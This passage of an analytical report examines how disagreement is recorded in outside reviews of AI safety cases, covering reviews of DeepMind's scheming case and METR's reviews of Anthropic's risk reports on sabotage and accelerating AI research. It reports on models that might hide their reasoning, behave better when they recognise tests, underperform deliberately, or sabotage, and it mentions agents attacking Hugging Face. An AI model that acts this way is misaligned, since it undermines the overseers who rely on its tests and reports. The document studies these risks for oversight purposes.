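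The reviewers also disagreed with DeepMind's logic. DeepMind argued that a model lacking either ability would be safe, but the reviewers thought that a model with only one might still do severe harm. For example, someone could give a stealthy model the information it lacked. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities.

They cited the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers although nobody had hidden anything. The outage is good evidence against DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But it was an accident, and DeepMind could reply that an argument about scheming covers only deliberate harm. That reply would work only if the top claim were narrower, as the reviewers wanted.

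They used words to rate how strongly the tests supported each claim, on a five-step scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They did not publish numbers because the probabilities needed would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
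| It lacks the stealth that would matter in actual use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in actual use | Weak |

The reviewers advised DeepMind to limit the top claim to scheming in a specified setting, or to add arguments covering the other ways the model could cause harm. Even the narrower claim would need better evidence, because it concerns actual use, where the reviewers rated the support as weak. In the counter-cases, they argued that DeepMind relied too heavily on tests that could not rule out deliberate underperformance, on human oversight it had barely described, and on tests of the model without evidence about the organisation running it.

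#### How much weight the review deserves

The team set out to show that the system was unsafe to offset the developer's bias, so readers should treat the team's findings as one side of an argument. It also judged the safety case by the standards for a release decision, although it could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make that decision or only as research. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so the reviewers' praise for Assurance 2.0 is not independent.

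The review team's own record gives some reason for caution about the method. The team had already found many of the main concerns in its first, unstructured reading, at least when it combined everyone's notes. The structured analysis left out a few significant points from that reading, such as DeepMind's assumption that a model either can scheme or cannot. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, note a wider lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and say that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible. The review does show that outsiders can find important gaps with about four person-months of work, even with little help from the developer.

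#### What the reviewers recommended

Several of the recommendations to developers would make disagreement easier to see. A safety case should include:

- the decision it supports, the exact version of the model, the setting in which people will use it and how long the argument remains valid
- every known defeater, with an estimate of the remaining risk and the reason for accepting it
- the parts of the argument that the developer considers weakest
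- the evidence that would overturn the conclusion

Reviewers should form their own opinion of the safety case's weakest parts and the remaining risk before they read the developer's. Where possible, developers should let them run tests and read records of the model's behaviour, and should answer their objections over several rounds. If a developer has to keep some evidence confidential, it should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

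Barrett and colleagues also recommend naming the organisation, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case that supports a release. People find it uncomfortable to criticise a colleague's work, and the organisation is responsible for the release anyway. Individual experts can still sign the defeaters.

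## How AI risk reports and outside reviews publish disagreement

The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked mostly from a published paper. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has had more evidence for its reviews of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, because Anthropic has shown it unpublished material. These reviews examine risk reports, in which a developer publishes its assessment of the risks of its models. A risk report may contain a safety case or only parts of one. In four reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed with the level of risk Anthropic had stated but disputed part of the basis for it.

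### The reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026

The earliest report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In October 2025 it published the report with two reviews, one by its own stress-testing team and one by METR. Readers benefit from having both an internal and an outside review, because a company's own reviewers know its systems well but depend on it for their jobs.

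METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It mainly objected to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The claim matters because developers read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is planning something harmful. METR said that Anthropic had not made clear which tasks the claim covered, and that it did not apply to simple reasoning, such as noticing that it is being tested. Opus 4 could therefore be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. The objection slightly lowered METR's confidence that the risk was low, but METR considered this possibility unlikely and did not think it would lead to significant sabotage risk.

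That explanation is the most useful part of the review, because readers learn what METR disputed and how the dispute affects the conclusion. The wording of the agreement is less helpful, because METR wrote "low" where Anthropic had written "very low but not negligible", and without a probability next to each phrase, readers can't tell whether the two differ.

Anthropic and METR both revised their documents several times during the 2025 review. Revision corrects errors, but it also removes the record of any objection that the developer accepted. In its next two reviews, METR preserved that record by publishing one review of the report as first received and another of the revised version, with an appendix on the differences. METR asks readers to use the earlier review. Panel organisers keep first-round estimates for the same reason.

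In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, the set of tests Anthropic used to look for misaligned behaviour. METR thought the model might have recognised some tests and behaved better as a result. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected the assessment had missed more. It said that several of the report's smaller claims were weak without further analysis and experiments.

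In its full review, METR (2026) lists the public evidence it used in addition to what Anthropic had written, including outside research, its own measurement of how long a task Opus 4.6 can complete, and early results from tests it had not yet released. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

The May 2026 review covered the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. The risk is that AI systems could do research without people and produce dangerous capabilities too quickly for anyone to manage. Anthropic rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe as very low for Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models, in any field of research. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who had used Opus 4.6.

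METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing could have affected the answers. Earlier METR research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a "no". As a hypothetical example of the problem with small samples, if one employee in ten had seen a model do a researcher's whole job, a random group of fifteen would have about a one-in-five chance of including none of them (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

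METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the original report to go on. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field.

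### Agreeing with a conclusion and accepting its argument

A reader who learns only that METR "agrees" with the February report will assume that Anthropic's evidence was good enough. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10 per cent estimate that a model has a dangerous ability. The developer's survey finds no sign of it, but the reviewer thinks a survey like this would find nothing nine times in ten even if the ability were there. The reviewer's own tests also find nothing, and they would miss the ability only one time in ten. A model without the ability would pass both. In odds, the calculation is

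after the survey: (0.10 / 0.90) × 0.9 = 0.10, a probability of about 9 per cent

after the reviewer's tests: 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01, a probability of about 1 per cent

At a decision threshold of 5 per cent, the reviewer agrees that the model is safe enough, but the risk based on the developer's argument alone is nearly twice the threshold. Readers would not learn this if the reviewer reported only agreement.

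The distinction between endorsing a conclusion and endorsing the argument for it matters most for the next model. Experience after release supported METR's agreement in both March and May, but a board deciding whether to release a new model has no such experience. A developer that reuses the old argument because an evaluator endorsed its conclusion may be relying on the part the evaluator rejected.

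A reviewer can also accept every step of an argument but reject the conclusion because it claims more than the argument covers. DeepMind's reviewers thought its top claim went too far in this way. An outside reviewer should therefore separately assess the conclusion, whether the developer's evidence establishes it, and any other evidence that affected the answer. METR's May review does all of this in its summary, so readers can tell that Anthropic needed a better survey and not a different risk level.

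METR can only partly show readers what its agreement is based on. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that rests on unpublished evidence. It notes that the risk report relied substantially on such evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. It also says that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

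### The August 2026 report and the warning threshold

In August 2026, Anthropic published its next full risk report, which was 186 pages long. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy to distinguish between models.

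By then the possibility METR had raised in May was the main subject. In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

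The public sentence gave the central estimate accurately but left out the important possibility that the true factor was above 2. If errors in either direction were equally likely, an estimate of 1.97 would make the chance of that almost even. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, so it would have put the chance lower, though evidently not so low as to be negligible. Any aggregate just below a threshold hides the chance that the true value is above it, and a range would have shown it.

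METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An Associated Press story on KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" how much acceleration was occurring.

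These two positions are consistent, because a company sets an early-warning threshold so that it can prepare while the risk is still low. The dispute is therefore more about what Anthropic should do next than about how dangerous its July models were. The reviewer's word "plausible" could mean a probability of 20 per cent or 60 per cent, and those might justify different responses. Because the threshold is meant to give early warning, there is a good case for acting before anyone is sure that a model has crossed it, but a policy has to specify how confident the company must be before it acts.

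### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving

METR published a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined test scores for unreleased models, training records and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff members. It did not try out the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

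In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusions at length, but in his own summary he calls METR's range a confidence interval, although METR did not present it as one. METR gave a formal 95 per cent interval only for the benchmark analysis, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many tests. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

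Brinsa explains that the interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement that also draws on interviews, surveys and unpublished evidence, so it is a better guide to what METR believed.

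The press version left out most of these qualifications. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), another copy of the Associated Press story, opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. METR had compared October 2026 with a nineteen-month period, and only for tasks that can be clearly specified and graded.

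METR judged that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, a rate of 2 would have been about 1.2 without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train models, did not explain the increase. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Overall progress may speed up by less, because an employee who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the training run.

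#### Disagreement within METR

METR reported that most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the project supported the figure of "about twice". This is more informative than a statement in the name of the whole organisation, but readers can't tell from "most" how many people disagreed or whether they thought the estimate was too high or too low. If three members of a team of ten preferred 1.3, Anthropic would have more reason to doubt that it had crossed its threshold than if they preferred 3. A report could give the minority's median estimate and main reason in one more sentence.

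METR handled an individual view differently in July 2026, when Kwa (2026) published a note on its site. The note opens with a warning that the assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree. It also says that an AI model had checked the mathematics but no other person had. In the note, Kwa infers how much coding tools had raised Anthropic researchers' output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa found that, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model he tried implied a researcher was more than twice as productive.

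That label takes only two sentences, and it prevents readers from citing the note as METR's position. It also makes clear that the dispute covers both the modelling assumptions and the result. Kwa estimated the output of individual researchers, not the pace at which models improve, so his figure is not an alternative to METR's November estimate.

After the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz). This is firmer than METR's official "plausible", but the two statements may not conflict, since METR's review concerned models from July and the assessment ran until late October. Anyone reporting on a reviewer's dissent needs to check such dates before recording it.

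Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Reviewers who change their minds after seeing the evidence are usually more persuasive than those who already held the same view. But readers would need to see what changed the reviewers' minds, and in this case they mostly can't.

#### What the redactions prevent readers from checking

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version. It kept METR's main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

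Readers can therefore see where material was redacted but can't evaluate it. For example, one of METR's more worrying findings was that it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. METR said it was not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, so an outside expert who suspects that METR missed one has little information to check.

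The redactions particularly damage the reporting of disagreement. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it. When evidence is this ambiguous, readers would especially want to compare the majority's reasoning with the minority's. Instead, METR wrote, the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

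Six weeks earlier, writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) had set out a stricter standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that outside scientists only have to trust them not to lie and can judge the hard questions themselves. Companies could then learn from one another's safety methods, and scientists who do not profit from faster progress could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, because it is hard to tell a careful investigation from a friendly one when only the verdict is published. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but the November assessment fell well short of her standard.

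Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended them in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing it.

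The safety argument for the redactions deserves some weight, because a technique that doubles the pace of research at one company could probably do something similar at another, and publishing it would spread the acceleration that METR was warning about. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial position, and the company was planning to sell shares to the public that month. Readers can't separate the two motives because Anthropic removed the evidence that would help them do so. A second evaluator or a government body could read the full text in private and report whether it agrees with METR. This wouldn't spread the techniques, but readers would have to trust two judgements instead of one.

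McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its risk thresholds. That report would answer METR's review only if it gave a probability that the July models had crossed the threshold and explained any difference from METR's view.

### Who controls what an evaluator publishes

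These terms were mostly a private matter between each company and its evaluator until autumn 2026, when they became a public dispute after companies promised "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. More than 200 researchers signed a letter in which evaluators asked for control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

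In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had taken a different position in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said Anthropic's position had begun to change by 8 October.

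Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

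In a statement of its own approach published on 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and that evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of three tiers also have fewer rights to publish.

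The terms of recent work and of the new tiers differ widely:

| Work or arrangement | What the developer may do | What evaluators may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | That Anthropic had these rights and made no redactions |
| METR and Redwood Research's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, 22 October 2026 | Redact sensitive information from a broad public summary | Nothing about the redactions |
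| METR's acceleration assessment of Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Approve or refuse publication | What Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's two higher tiers | Require narrowly defined redactions | Their findings, and any objection to a redaction, without revealing what it hides |

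Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose the veto listed in the table's top row. They had agreed to the work before the October announcement and had only the internal risk report to read. After comments from Anthropic, they changed some wording and improved some methodology, but changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about their review, but when a developer has a veto, readers see only the reviews it doesn't block. If the developer allows nine favourable reviews and blocks a critical one, all nine published reviewers can truthfully report that they weren't blocked.

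OpenAI's pilot review disclosed the least to readers. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had agreed not to disclose redactions independently. Under such terms, readers cannot tell whether the evaluators and OpenAI disagreed. Both evaluators said they expected future reviews to be more open.

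For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. Even with four companies involved, METR was able to state at the top of the report that, except where the text said otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers of the OpenAI pilot had no such assurance.

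Anthropic's higher tiers come closest to what a minority view needs, because a developer can neither block the finding nor hide the fact that the evaluator objects to a redaction. The November assessment does not test those tiers. McCandlish said the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, and the right to redact "any non-public information" is much broader than a right to make narrowly defined redactions. The next dispute will probably be over what counts as narrow, because the facts a company regards as trade secrets are often the ones that determine the risk.

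GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from an AI policy research organisation, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. A fixed schedule would help dissent appear in time to influence decisions. Brinsa points out that a model may already be helping to build its successor while outsiders are still discussing the previous model, and a dissent published after the decision to use the model this way has little chance of affecting it.

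#### Pressure that no contract mentions

Even with full control of the text, an evaluator would not be entirely independent, because developers select their evaluators and can choose not to invite them again. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR takes no payment for its work and is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

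METR and Redwood were unusually open about the limits on their access and OpenAI's influence on their report when they investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, apart from the redactions of non-public information. They also admitted that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

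Readers can allow for that influence only because the evaluators disclosed it. A statement about redactions would not have revealed it, because the evaluators made the choices themselves. One possible safeguard is to confidentially share the evaluators' first draft with someone who does not depend on the developer for access, and ask whether the published version is noticeably milder.

### Disagreement inside the companies

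Outside reviewers learn of a developer's decision late and rely on the material the developer shows them. Employees may have objected much earlier. In October 2025, Anthropic released its stress-testing team's review, which is the clearest example of a company publishing an internal assessment of its own safety argument. Readers could compare the team's views with METR's, but a team's review does not necessarily record which employees opposed a release or why.

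Other bodies within a company's structure can also request an outside review. Mowshowitz, in his earlier *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested one for the August report but had not, and he thought it should next time. If the trust made the request, the people whose report is under review would not be commissioning their own reviewer.

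The 2025 safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out who makes decisions, but they do not commit either company to publish a split among its advisers or the reasons of anyone who opposed a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year, a corporate governance body determines whether a safety case is adequate. If a company reports only that an advisory group recommended deployment, outsiders cannot tell whether every member agreed.

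The nuclear regulator's staff can attach an objection to a document before anyone signs it. An AI company could let its staff do the same with the recommendation to its leadership. It could then publish the number of objections, the disputed claims and the answers, with confidential details removed.

### What the law requires

Voluntary terms can change from one review to the next, as they did several times in October 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The accord includes independent evaluation but, as Reuters notes, does not specify how the reviews should work.

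California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. As enacted, the Act does not require the developer to publish what those evaluators concluded. If METR reviewed a company's assessment and found the evidence inadequate, the company could report the review and leave out the finding. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a serious omission, but a regulator would first have to learn of the disagreement.

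The Act's redaction rule is stricter than the terms of OpenAI's pilot review. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents the Act requires, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule does not cover an evaluator's separate report.

The Act also requires large developers to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel, and to report regularly to officers and directors on what comes through it. The channel is for employees who believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the company has broken the Act. An employee who thinks the safety case should give a figure of 20 per cent instead of 1 per cent might not qualify, and the company does not have to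 publish the objection.

Developers can choose to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to include any available reports from independent evaluators in the model report they send to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and including a report does not mean that the developer endorses it. The AI Office therefore has a good chance of reading a reviewer's disagreement in the reviewer's own words. The public may see only a summary of the model report, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information, and the Code does not require that summary to mention the disagreement.

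## How a reviewer should weigh a minority view

A regulator or outside reviewer who receives a dissent still has to decide how far it should affect the decision. Counting the people on each side is quick, but it says little when the experts share their evidence, and it ignores how much harm the decision could do. A reviewer should ask five questions instead, in this order:

1. Would the decision change if the minority were right?
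2. Is the view technically defensible?
3. Does it rest on evidence that the majority has already answered?
4. Did the members of the majority reach their view independently of one another?
5. What would settle the matter, and can the decision wait for it?

### Working through the questions

The easiest check is whether the minority view would change the decision, and it may be the only check needed. If the dissenter on the power-grid panel put the yearly risk at 0.0005, the system would meet the threshold of 0.001 by everyone's estimate, and the reviewer could record her objection without investigating it further. But the reviewer has to check more than her probability, because the dissenter may accept the majority's figure and still think a failure would do ten times as much damage.

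If the minority view would change the decision, the reviewer checks that both sides' views are technically defensible, as a seismic hazard team would, and then compares each of the dissenter's reasons with the reply to it. Suppose the dissenter says that the system concealed its mistakes in 3 of 40 simulated storms, and the developer replies that it has run for two years without a blackout. The reply may be true, but a system that conceals mistakes only in storms would also have a good record in calm weather. The reviewer can check whether the developer could have given the same reply if the dissenter were right. METR made this kind of judgement when it found that Anthropic's staff survey showed little about the overall risk. The check can also count against a dissenter. If the developer shows that a faulty simulator caused all three results and she keeps her estimate at 0.01, she needs to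 explain what else supports it.

### Why a head count is weak evidence

Suppose ten specialists judge whether the grid system conceals its mistakes. Nine say no and one says yes. The reviewer starts with no opinion and thinks each specialist has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If all ten worked independently, each "no" multiplies the odds against concealment by 0.7/0.3, and the "yes" divides them by the same amount. The odds against concealment are then

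(0.7 / 0.3)⁹⁻¹ ≈ 879 to 1

But with the same nine-to-one vote, the odds are even if the nine all read one test report and accepted it, because their answers carry no more information than a single answer. If they worked as three teams of three, and each team ran its own test, the odds are (0.7 / 0.3)³⁻¹, or about 5.4 to 1.

Most panels are somewhere in between. When n experts estimate a quantity with errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

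n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than two.

Experts' errors are correlated when they use the same data, trained in the same methods or work for the same employer. Engineers who learned to rely on one simulation program will all miss whatever it leaves out. Employees of one company have usually seen the same internal presentations, and they may all lose money if the company delays a release. The reviewer can ask each member of the majority which evidence their view depends on, when they formed it and whether they would keep it if a particular test turned out to be faulty. If eight of the nine majority members would change their minds, the reviewer should examine that test. Similarly, two dissenters who rely on the same transcripts count for little more than one.

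Language models make head counts even less reliable. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of models overstated the consensus when they replayed a human discussion.

### How much credence justifies a delay?

The reviewer's credence in the dissenter's view, w, is the probability that she is right. Suppose she puts the probability of a serious failure at 0.01, while the others average about 0.00004. Delaying the system would cost one thousandth of the loss from a failure, and would halve the risk because engineers would have time to find faults. The reviewer's overall estimate of the risk is

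risk = 0.01w + 0.00004(1 − w)

If the loss is L, the delay saves half of risk × L on average and costs 0.001 × L. It is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.002, which means

w > (0.002 − 0.00004) / (0.01 − 0.00004) ≈ 0.197

The reviewer should therefore favour a delay if they think the dissenter has about a 20 per cent chance or more of being right. A reviewer who gives her a 25 per cent chance should still delay, even though they think she is probably wrong.

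When the developer compared the same panel's average with a fixed threshold of 0.001, a weight of about 10 per cent on the dissenter was enough to fail the system. The required weight is about twice as high here because the delay removes only half of the risk. A credence of 11 per cent would justify a delay that removed nine tenths of the risk, but the reviewer would have to be certain that the dissenter was right to justify one that removed only one tenth. A dissenter who asks for more time should therefore explain how the developer would use it.

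The reviewer has to estimate their credence in the minority view from the quality of the evidence, the replies and the independence of the majority, but often doesn't need an exact figure. A reviewer who puts it between 2 and 10 per cent can let the system go ahead, and one who puts it between 30 and 60 per cent should delay it. The reviewer needs to investigate further before deciding only if the range includes 20 per cent.

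The required credence also depends on the size of the loss. In the table, the delay always costs 10 million dollars and still halves the risk.

| Loss from a serious failure | Cost of delay as a share of the loss | Credence needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/100 | Not justified even if the dissenter is certainly right |
| $2 billion | 1/200 | 100% |
| $5 billion | 1/500 | 40% |
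| $10 billion | 1/1,000 | 20% |
| $100 billion | 1/10,000 | 1.6% |
| $500 billion | 1/50,000 | 0%, since the majority's own estimate is enough |

If the loss is 500 billion dollars, it no longer matters which side is right about the probability, so the two sides could stop arguing about it and check the estimate of the loss.

#### Claims of enormous loss

This method fails if critics can name any loss they like. Suppose a critic claims that the grid system has a 0.01 probability of causing a loss of 10²⁰ dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The reviewer finds this absurd and gives it a credence of one in a billion. The expected loss is still a billion dollars, so halving it is worth 500 million dollars, fifty times the cost of the delay. If the reviewer cuts the credence by a factor of a thousand, the critic can add three zeros to the loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's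 mugging. A second critic could claim an equally large loss from delaying the system, and the reviewer would have no sensible way to choose between them.

The reviewer should therefore test whether a view is defensible before using it in any calculation, and should give an indefensible view no weight, as in a seismic study. The claimed loss needs its own evidence, separate from the evidence for the probability. An engineer can investigate the steps described in "The system could spread a fault to every utility that uses the same software", even though this has never happened, but "The system might have powers nobody has thought of" describes no steps to investigate.

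A strict screen may exclude real dangers that nobody has seen before. A reviewer can reduce this risk by asking for a mechanism rather than past examples. But even very little credence in a view that passes may justify a delay, as the table shows for a loss of 100 billion dollars, so the reviewer should publish the reasons for admitting or excluding each view.

### Can a dissent be harmful?

Some philosophers would screen dissent for harm as well as for errors. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner, in a 2015 paper on climate scepticism, argued that dissent from a scientific hypothesis damages the search for knowledge if four conditions all hold:

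- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The dissenting research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

A "producer risk" here is the cost to industry of restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary. The criteria are aimed at people who play down a danger. Suppose a consultant paid by the developer tests the grid system only in good weather, then rejects the hypothesis that it conceals its mistakes. All four conditions could hold, because the developer avoids the cost of a delay and the public suffers the blackouts. The dissenter who wants a delay doesn't meet the third condition, because she is asking the developer to bear a cost to protect the public.

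Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody has criteria that reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent. People disagree about which consequences are severe, and a good dissenter may be challenging the established standards. Attempts to discourage bad dissent can also deter critics who are right. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather address the causes of public distrust in scientists and the disagreements over values behind many policy disputes.

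In *Minority Reports*, Dang (2023) calls identifying appropriate dissent a "notoriously difficult" problem and recommends that scientific groups without a consensus publish a minority report alongside the majority's. She expects few fringe reports from groups whose members respond to reasons and care about the truth. The US National Institutes of Health allowed minority reports in a programme that produced more than 160 statements on medical questions between 1977 and 2013. Its panels used the option only three times, though some members may have kept quiet about their disagreement.

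De Melo-Martín and Intemann have the stronger case when someone wants to stop a dissent from being published. A reviewer's job is easier, because giving an argument little weight doesn't stop anyone from making it. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions can help the reviewer decide what to examine most closely, especially if one side avoids a loss while other people bear the risk. In a review of an AI system, that side may well be the majority, if most of its members work for the developer.

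### Okamura's warning about Fukushima

In 869 the Jogan earthquake, off north-eastern Japan, sent a tsunami over the Sendai plain. An official chronicle recorded about 1,000 drownings. In *Fault model of the unusual AD 869 earthquake off Miyagi, Japan*, Satake, Sawai and colleagues combined that record with computer simulations and the layers of sediment the waves had left inland to estimate what kind of earthquake had caused the tsunami.

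One of those colleagues, the seismologist Yukinobu Okamura, attended a meeting of Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), in June 2009. The group was reviewing a Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) report on whether its Fukushima Daiichi plant could withstand earthquakes. Lincoln Daily News (2012), in an Associated Press story, quotes Okamura asking why TEPCO had not touched on the Jogan tsunami at all and saying, "I find it unacceptable."

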